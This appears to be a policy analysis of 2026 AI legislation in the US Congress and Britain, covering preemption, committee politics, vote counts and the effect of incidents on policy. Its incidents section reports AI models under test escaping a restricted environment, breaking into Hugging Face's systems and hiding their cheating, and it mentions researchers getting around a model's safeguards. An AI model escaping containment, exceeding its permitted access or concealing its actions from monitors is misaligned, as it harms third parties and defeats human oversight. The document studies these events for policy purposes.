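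Companies want a federal ceiling because it would give them a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on how much state laws slow adoption, which is disputed. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law, and LawAI argues that the ones in force place little burden on developers.

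LawAI doesn't oppose preemption in principle, but it argues that Congress has usually decided how to regulate a technology first and then displaced only the state laws that got in the way. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, stopped states from regulating fares and routes but left them in charge of matters like airport zoning. The 2025 moratorium was extraordinarily broad by that standard, while Section 9(b) is close to the usual pattern because it covers roughly the same subjects as the federal duties.

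Some companies have a more qualified position. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. In October it circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws and let a federal judge suspend a dangerous model at the Commerce Department's request. Bullock considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Committees and the agenda

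A House committee can block a bill by not acting on it. A majority of the House can sign a petition to force a vote, but members of the majority party rarely do so against their own leaders. The FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Speaker, Mike Johnson, controlled the floor schedule, and in September Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. At that point, Obernolte still hoped for a first hearing in November.

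Rival bills give power to different agencies, which brings in different committees. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), so it would probably involve another committee. Legislators who agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model can still disagree about who should write the bill.

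One proposed remedy is a select committee, which the House can create for a particular subject. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker from January 2027, declined in October to rule one out for AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. A chair decides which bills reach a committee vote, so they have a lot to lose. Zoe Lofgren, who is due to lead the Science Committee, names AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

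Lofgren also belongs to the Democratic commission whose co-chairs rejected the June draft, as does Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. The FRONTIER Act would need approval from both of their committees, which gives Trahan another reason to replace the ceiling with a floor.

The House will probably decide whether to create a select committee on AI in the rules it adopts in January, after private negotiations. Many select committees can hold hearings but can't send bills to the floor. An AI committee without that power could draw attention to the issue, but the existing committee chairs would still control the bills.

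The Senate has a similar dispute. Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint House-Senate committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost a contest for the Democratic leadership to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. Maria Cantwell, who is expected to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published her own framework for AI legislation, which includes mandatory incident reporting.

### The votes in the next Congress

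Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026). Lau and colleagues put the House at 259 or more Democrats and 173 Republicans.

| To do this | Votes needed | Democrats have | Shortfall |
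|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

The House figures add up to 432 of 435 seats. If Democrats hold the other three, they will be 28 votes short of a House override instead of 31. The table also assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat defects.

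The same vote counts make it harder to loosen the rules. A Republican bill to override state laws would start with 44 Senate votes and need 16 Democrats to end a filibuster, compared with seven in 2025. It would also need floor time in a House that Democrats control. A federal ceiling on state rules is therefore likely to pass only as part of a bargain that includes the strong federal duties Democrats want.

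A stricter law needs 4 Republican senators if Trump would sign it and 11 if he would veto it. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, so finding four doesn't look impossible. But Republicans may ask for a ceiling in return, which some Democrats could refuse.

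Finding 11 Republican senators and about 30 representatives to defy the president would be much harder. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), although the voluntary accord he signed with AI companies in September left regulation possible. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats might align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which also covers children's safety, electricity prices and copyright. This could give Trump a reason to sign a bill, but Daniels doubted that Democrats could do it and still satisfy their own voters.

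### Leicht's forecast

In early 2026 Leicht predicted that Congress would remain deadlocked on AI until the November midterms. A policy window would open soon after the new Congress met, because far fewer legislators would be content to do nothing. It would close as the presidential primaries approached, around late 2027, leaving less than a year to pass a law.

He thinks the primaries matter because candidates who want to campaign on an issue have a reason to keep it unresolved. A Republican could attack Vice President JD Vance over the administration's record on AI, for example, and left-wing Democrats could attack moderates for being close to the industry. A bipartisan law would make both attacks less useful.

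The first prediction was right, though it is usually safe to predict that Congress will not pass a law. His explanation fits the evidence less well. Democratic leaders held out for better terms in June, as he expected, but the 107 Democrats who asked Johnson for a vote in September were, at least publicly, unwilling to wait. They may have wanted a law, or wanted voters to see Johnson refuse.

Leicht also assumed that majorities would stay thin, so that a few ambitious defectors could sink a deal. That is less likely in the House, where Democrats can lose 41 members and still pass a bill. But their large majority could hurt the chances of a law if they feel strong enough to refuse a ceiling and send Trump a bill that he vetoes. Leicht thought Trump would probably sign anything Congress agreed on, because a veto would be a liability for Vance. That argument is weaker for a bill that passes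 with only four Republican senators than for one with broad support in both parties.

Leicht could still be right about the window even if no law passes in 2027, since most windows close unused. What legislators do beforehand would be better evidence. If the window is real, House and Senate committees should vote on frontier AI bills by the summer of 2027, and party leaders should give at least one floor time. If none gets that far by the autumn, the claim that few legislators would accept inaction will look wrong. If Congress passes a major AI law in 2028, with both parties' primaries under way, Leicht will have been wrong about why the window closes.

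## What did the AI incidents and scandals of 2026 change?

Three episodes in 2026 made AI look dangerous to people in Congress and the White House who had mostly treated it as an industry to promote. By 5 December they had led to a voluntary testing scheme, new export controls on chips, and many bills and hearings, but no federal law on how frontier developers build or test their models. Congress was also close to limiting chip sales to China.

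| Episode | Proposal that already existed | First formal response | Binding change by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts its Mythos model, April | None known | Executive order, 2 June | Duties for federal agencies, none for developers |
| OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face, July | Drafts of two House bills | Both bills introduced, 23 July | No new federal rule |
| Nvidia scandal, from 29 October | Three bills on chip exports | Commerce Department rule, 16 November | Limits on remote use of chips, with the three bills awaiting a vote |

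### From Mythos to the June executive order

Nobody had been hurt when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, but the model's hacking ability alarmed the government and Wall Street, according to Gold in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, also says Mythos partly inspired the order that followed.

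President Trump planned to sign the executive order at a White House ceremony on 20 May. He cancelled the ceremony with a few hours' notice, when some of the invited technology executives were already on their way. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and that it could have been a "blocker" for AI development. For several days the order seemed to have been abandoned, and observers attributed the cancellation to lobbying by the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and others, according to thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

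A source told Gold that a meeting of senior advisers and cabinet members on 1 June helped push a new version through. Trump signed it the next day as Executive Order 14409. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the order as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes to the order since the May draft. The government would get access to a model for up to 30 days, rather than up to 90, before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. The order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

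An executive order has only one veto player, the president, so everyone else could only try to persuade him. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi, was surprised that such a small concession satisfied Trump, who had found the earlier text too burdensome. The cut from 90 days may have mattered more than it seems, because some developers now replace a model in less time than that. But Trump's advisers may also have convinced him that he had to do something about Mythos, in which case the exact number of days mattered less.

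*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access and help choose the outside partners that receive it first. The mandatory parts apply to federal agencies, which had 30 days to prioritize defending their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

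Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This rules out licensing under the order's testing scheme, but it doesn't prevent Congress from passing a licensing law or a president from using another legal power to restrict a model.

Some observers doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. thezvi calls it licensing by another name, because a developer that refused could expect trouble from the government and might lose federal contracts. Ball thinks it creates the machinery for a licensing system. He also objects to the secrecy, since most AI company employees lack security clearance and couldn't find out whether the model they were training was covered. Neil Chilson welcomes Section 3(c) and the shorter period, but points out that officials have no firm deadline for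 deciding whether a model is covered. A developer could therefore wait much longer than 30 days.

Later in June, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed that the government didn't need the order to restrict a model. The Commerce Department imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone.

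### Two bills in two days

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier and found no sign of changes to the models it hosts publicly. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf called the incident a "wake-up call", according to the German broadcaster DW.

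On 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. Trahan said the breach might be the first in a series of escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

The speed is less impressive than it looks, because most of the drafting came before the news.

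| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Obernolte and Trahan publish the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew |
| 25 June | Moran introduces a separate AI Incident Reporting Act |
| 13 July | Date stamped on the Kill Switch Act draft |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an intrusion by an AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI identifies its own models as the cause |
| 23 July | House members introduce the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |

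Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out this order of events, but its headline overstates it, since only the bill's draft came before the breach became public. Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* reports that, before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed that the NSA test powerful models.

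The breach may explain why the sponsors chose that week and why so many journalists covered the bills, but it can't explain the bills' main ideas. This pattern fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs.

### Why the Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security.

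After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use any of these controls. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

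TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the event behind the bill might not qualify for a shutdown order under it. The bill defines a covered incident as one that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models were taking an internal test of their hacking ability, so the company could argue that the breach was part of structured testing.

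The government could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment", which the models had left. But OpenAI could rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. A court would have to decide whether a test that reaches another company's computers still counts as testing.

OpenAI might have a second defence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

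There is a good reason to exclude testing. Developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a law that treated every alarming result as an emergency would discourage them from looking for it. But tests can be unusually risky, because developers may switch off some of the safeguards that protect the public version, as OpenAI did in this case. A narrower exclusion could cover a test only while the model stays inside the test environment.

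*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face breach and the June action against Anthropic. The Anthropic case also seems to fall outside the draft. The secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents are interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The list does not include finding a way around a model's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would allow emergency orders before an incident had occurred.

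### Hearings, but no new duties

Most of the formal scrutiny came in September. On the 10th, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation into OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Separately, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that week to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. How much of this was due to the Hugging Face breach is unclear, because an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned publicly over safety.

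OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause, as other companies often must. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing negligence and consumer protection laws might already apply but would produce confusing results. He recommended considering strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for physical injury and damage to critical infrastructure.

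The senators also returned to a familiar dispute over China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters shared some of that concern. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government that controls its internet so tightly would let rogue AI agents operate freely. The breach had made loss of control harder to dismiss, but it hadn't settled how far stricter rules would set the United States back in competition with China, and that question matters more to some of the senators whose votes a law would need.

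On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it to pass before the new Congress in January. His election on 18 November as the fourth-ranking House Democrat will probably help him more once the new Congress begins, since Republicans control the House schedule until then.

A court may act before Congress does. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants an injunction barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit meritless. If the nonprofit won, the breach would have led to a binding restriction without any new statute, but the restriction would apply only to OpenAI.

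### Nvidia and the defense bill

The third episode concerned the chips used to train and run AI models. In 2025 Congress considered the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese companies could. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia, with White House backing, got the measure removed from the annual defense bill. The administration then let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

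The scandal began on 29 October 2026, when the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Huang maintains that he never believed the former executive was a spy and that Nvidia obeyed the law.

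The Commerce Department acted before Congress did. Its rule of 16 November was the first policy response to the scandal, according to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). On 23 November, the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its list of restricted buyers.

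The scandal probably affected the date of the rule more than its contents, since officials are unlikely to have written such a long and technical text in 18 days. The rule closed a loophole, but it also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had set licensing requirements for chip exports worldwide and controlled exports of some advanced models. The Trump administration had already decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

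In Congress, too, the proposals predated the scandal. On 17 July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported an attempt to put three of them in the defense bill. Eastland describes the current versions:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad |
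| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of exported AI chips |
| Match Act | Further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by foreign companies such as ASML |

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final defense bill. People familiar with the private talks told Eastland that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the negotiators needed. He gave it shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang as the witness. The administration usually lobbies for last changes at this stage, so the bills had passed the riskiest part of the process.

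Nvidia had been an effective informal blocker of export controls in 2025, but the scandal badly weakened it. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, argues that supporters of controls won because their strongest opponent had become the best example of the problem. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, both began to say that new limits were likely.

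Other things had changed besides the scandal. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, so Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms while they still controlled the text. Nvidia had already told investors not to expect revenue from China. At the end of November it announced that some overseas customers would have to use its location-tracking software, although an industry group it belongs to had earlier doubted that tracking would work. The scandal did not weaken the main argument against controls, that shutting Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market in which to grow.

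### Where the defense bill stands

The three chip bills were not yet law on 5 December. The House had passed its version of the defense bill by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before because of the war with Iran.

On 3 December Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would combine government funding with other measures, possibly including the defense bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Thune hoped to publish the text that weekend, because government funding runs out on 11 December. Some Democrats still wanted a clause to cut off money for the war. Twelve senators were also asking to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth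 urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Either dispute, though unrelated to chips, could delay the chip measures.

Trump could veto the package, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks he would have to sign almost anything in a bill that funds his defense priorities, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). On the morning of 3 December, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Scott's approval later that day should have raised that chance. Congress has also passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

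### Do warning events work?

Many people who work on AI policy expect a shocking event to make their proposals politically possible. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that they rely on this too much. Safeguards may prevent most small harms, so that the first serious harm is a disaster. Near misses seldom make national headlines. Investigators may not discover that AI was involved until the public has lost interest, or the event may draw attention to a less important problem. Once politicians have taken sides, later events may change few minds.

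The near misses of 2026 attracted far more attention than Leicht expected. Mythos had harmed nobody when officials began work on the order, and a breach with limited damage was the main subject of a Senate hearing ten weeks later. His doubts about their effect on policy were better founded, because neither episode led to a new legal duty for developers. These cases are also a biased test, since nobody can study a near miss that stayed secret. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim similarly worried that companies might never report many incidents.

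The cause of the Hugging Face breach also came out quickly. Hugging Face identified an AI agent as the intruder, and within five days OpenAI had named its own models. But OpenAI had records of the test and chose to disclose them. A criminal using a stolen or freely downloadable model would neither keep such records nor disclose the breach. Even in this favourable case, senators were still learning the scale in late September, when Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR testified that roughly 700 agents had taken part and had spent days hiding their cheating on the test.

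Leicht's most accurate prediction was that governments would respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by improving cybersecurity rather than by regulating the models. Mythos only showed that such attacks were possible, but the June order fits the prediction closely. Its binding parts concern government networks, and its test measures only hacking ability. The order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a dangerous biological virus.

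For people worried about rogue models, the Nvidia scandal was largely a distraction, but it drew attention to the right problem for legislators who had been trying to limit chip sales since 2025. Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, but the case became a political crisis only when it involved Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's private life. Elizabeth Warren felt the need to tell the committee that his affairs were not the main question (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

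Later incidents seem to have mattered so far as well as the first, since legislators used them to strengthen the case they had built on earlier ones. In August, for example, Lieu cited further unauthorised hacks by AI models as a reason to pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But more incidents don't necessarily change votes, and the Kill Switch Act was still in committee almost four months later.

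### Did the first window open too early?

Leicht has also argued that a policy window can open too soon for AI safety advocates. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) looks back at the window that opened with ChatGPT in late 2022, before models had most of the dangerous abilities that advocates feared. Companies would have borne the costs of regulation immediately, while the benefits would have come later and been hard to see. Some officials came away believing that AI-designed pathogens were an urgent threat, and advocates lost credibility when evidence at the time pointed to a limited risk. Campaigns such as the one for California's S.B. 1047 also brought together opponents who could organise faster the next time.

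He thinks advocates should have put more effort into new public bodies, such as the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. These provoked less opposition than regulation and could have become trusted advisers by the time the risks were more concrete.

The events of 2026 support his expectation that visible incidents would eventually make the danger easier to explain. His prediction about opponents has been less accurate, since OpenAI fought S.B. 1047 but supported Illinois's audit law two years later. The alternative he recommends has also proved fragile. The US government has narrowed the mission of its AI Safety Institute, as gabsherm notes, and other advisory bodies have gone dormant or lost their mandate. Trump's order creating a test for frontier models put the NSA in charge of the result.

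Early attempts at regulation also produced drafts that legislators could use later. S.B. 53 grew out of the failure of S.B. 1047, and the FRONTIER Act borrows from the state laws that followed. Leicht accepts that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, because advocates who waited for a better window might never get one.

### The case for preparing in advance

Besides the law on reporting cyberattacks, gabsherm gives two other examples of laws that drew on proposals from before a crisis. The terms of the 2008 bank rescue built on a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. gabsherm advises advocates to keep proposals short, get to know legislative staff, and circulate a clear account of the problem in advance.

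These examples again include only laws that passed. The Kill Switch Act and the chip bills make a better comparison because both had drafts ready and supporters in both parties. The chip bills were also part of negotiations over a must-pass bill, had the approval of the relevant congressional leaders and faced a weakened opponent. The Kill Switch Act had to get through its committee and both chambers on its own. Two cases are suggestive at best, but a ready draft seems to help most when its sponsors also have a way to bring it to a vote.

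A bill drafted in advance can also be a poor fit for the event that makes it popular. Romano criticised financial laws for this, and the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing is a small example. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure and mentioned the breach in their announcement, but they apparently did not have time to change the definition. By contrast, supporters of the chip bills circulated revised language in November and softened parts of the Match Act.

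Leicht advises getting better at quickly finding out whether AI caused a harm, and building alliances with groups that work on other AI problems, such as unions. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to do some of this investigating. When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and advise Congress. But a caucus has no power to demand documents or testimony, so it will depend on what companies are willing to tell it.

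## Do countries with fewer veto players regulate AI faster?

Countries with fewer veto players don't reliably regulate AI faster. Since July 2024, Britain's government has needed almost nobody else's consent to pass a law. It promised binding rules for frontier developers, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Japan's government lacked a majority in its lower house in 2025 but still passed an AI law within three months.

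| Country | Who had to agree | What they adopted | Time taken | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A government with a large majority | Nothing on frontier models | No bill more than two years after the promise | Testing of models is voluntary |
| China | The internet regulator and six other bodies | Measures on generative AI, 2023 | 3 months from draft to final text | In force, with no general AI law |
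| South Korea | A one-chamber parliament and the president | AI Basic Act, 2024 | 7 months in a new parliament, after earlier bills expired | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan | Two chambers, one without a government majority | AI promotion law, 2025 | 3 months from cabinet approval | In force, with no fines |
| Canada | A minority government, its allies and two chambers | Nothing | Bill died after two and a half years | The bill never became law |

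The times are only roughly comparable because they start from different points. Even so, counting veto players would not have correctly ranked these countries by speed. The EU has more veto players than Britain, yet it finished a much more demanding law in three years.

### Britain's missing bill

The party with a majority in the House of Commons forms Britain's government and controls most of the chamber's timetable. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them, and by convention it doesn't reject a promise from the winning party's manifesto. Labour won 411 of the 650 Commons seats in July 2024. Its manifesto, quoted in Computing's *Kicking the can*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

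The first delay came within two weeks. Ministers were expected to announce an AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a parliamentary session, but dropped it at the last minute without explanation, according to Nover in *From Sunak to Starmer*. The speech said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

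Ministers then planned a short bill that would have made companies submit large language models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. They meant to publish it before Christmas 2024 but delayed it until at least the following summer. By June 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next parliamentary session that would also cover copyright, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*.

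Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, dropped that plan too. In December 2025 the chair of a Commons committee asked her whether there would be an AI bill. Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing Bill", and the chair replied that this sounded like a no (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025)).

The government had enough time for an AI bill, since the session lasted from July 2024 until 29 April 2026, according to Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). The next King's Speech, in May, again contained no AI bill. According to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), AI appeared mainly in a plan to let businesses test new products under controlled conditions where existing rules slow them down. The plan gives limited room to loosen the rules, although Labour had promised to tighten them.

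### Able to act, but not willing

Britain's experience is consistent with veto player theory, since even a single ruling party can choose to leave the law unchanged, but it is a reason not to use the theory to predict how quickly a country will regulate. It is harder to explain why ministers who had promised a law stopped wanting one.

The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reports that, in February 2025, anonymous Labour sources said ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government's actions that month fit this account. It declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, as did the United States, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). But Trump's return to office can't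 explain the first delay, because ministers pulled the bill in July 2024, before he won the election.

Britain did have a lot to lose. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that the government's AI growth zones, which speed up approval for data centres, had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. He also said Britain could not expect to make its own equivalent of Nvidia's chips for years, and that one of his first tasks had been to negotiate for 100,000 of them. The committee's chair pointed out that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. In these conditions a minister can work out, without being threatened, that a dispute with Washington or an American company might be expensive.

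But the same government was prepared to impose rules on American technology companies when it cared enough, so fear of losing investment was evidently not an absolute bar. On the day Narayan gave that evidence, Kendall named a ban on social media for under-16s as one of her three proudest achievements (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)). LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributes the missing AI bill to "competing priorities", and the social media ban appears to have been one of them.

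Kyle probably made his AI bill harder to pass by adding copyright to it. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney were fighting a plan to let companies train AI on their work unless they opted out, and the House of Lords had voted to make companies disclose the copyrighted material they used. Adding a second issue can help a blocked bill pass, but nobody in Parliament was blocking Kyle's short bill, so adding copyright mostly brought it new opponents.

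Ministers also had an argument on the merits. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by existing regulators in fields such as medicine and finance. That position is respectable, but it doesn't explain the missing bill, because Labour had promised to regulate only the few models outside this majority.

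### Britain in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems, OpenAI urged Britain to pass stricter rules for the handful of companies with the most powerful models, including itself. Its European policy chief said a political window was clearly opening, according to Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología*.

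This weakens the idea that ministers were still holding back to please AI companies. OpenAI had its own interests. It wanted the law to leave out start-ups with weaker models, and it may have expected a narrow law to prevent a broader one. But a minister who wanted to legislate could have quoted OpenAI's statement to anyone worried about investment.

More than 70 members of the two houses went further and asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to impose one. The government refused to back it but said it was exploring narrower action on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon,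 While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Because ministers control the parliamentary timetable, they can ignore such bills, though they could also use that control to pass a bill quickly.

In the autumn, Narayan gave a new reason for doing nothing. He said copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even a ban on training models in Britain would not cover models that companies train in America and sell to British customers.

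In November a Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The AI Security Institute is widely respected but has no legal right to test a model before release. Developers have no duty to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a release (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)). Labour's short bill would have begun to supply roughly these powers two years earlier.

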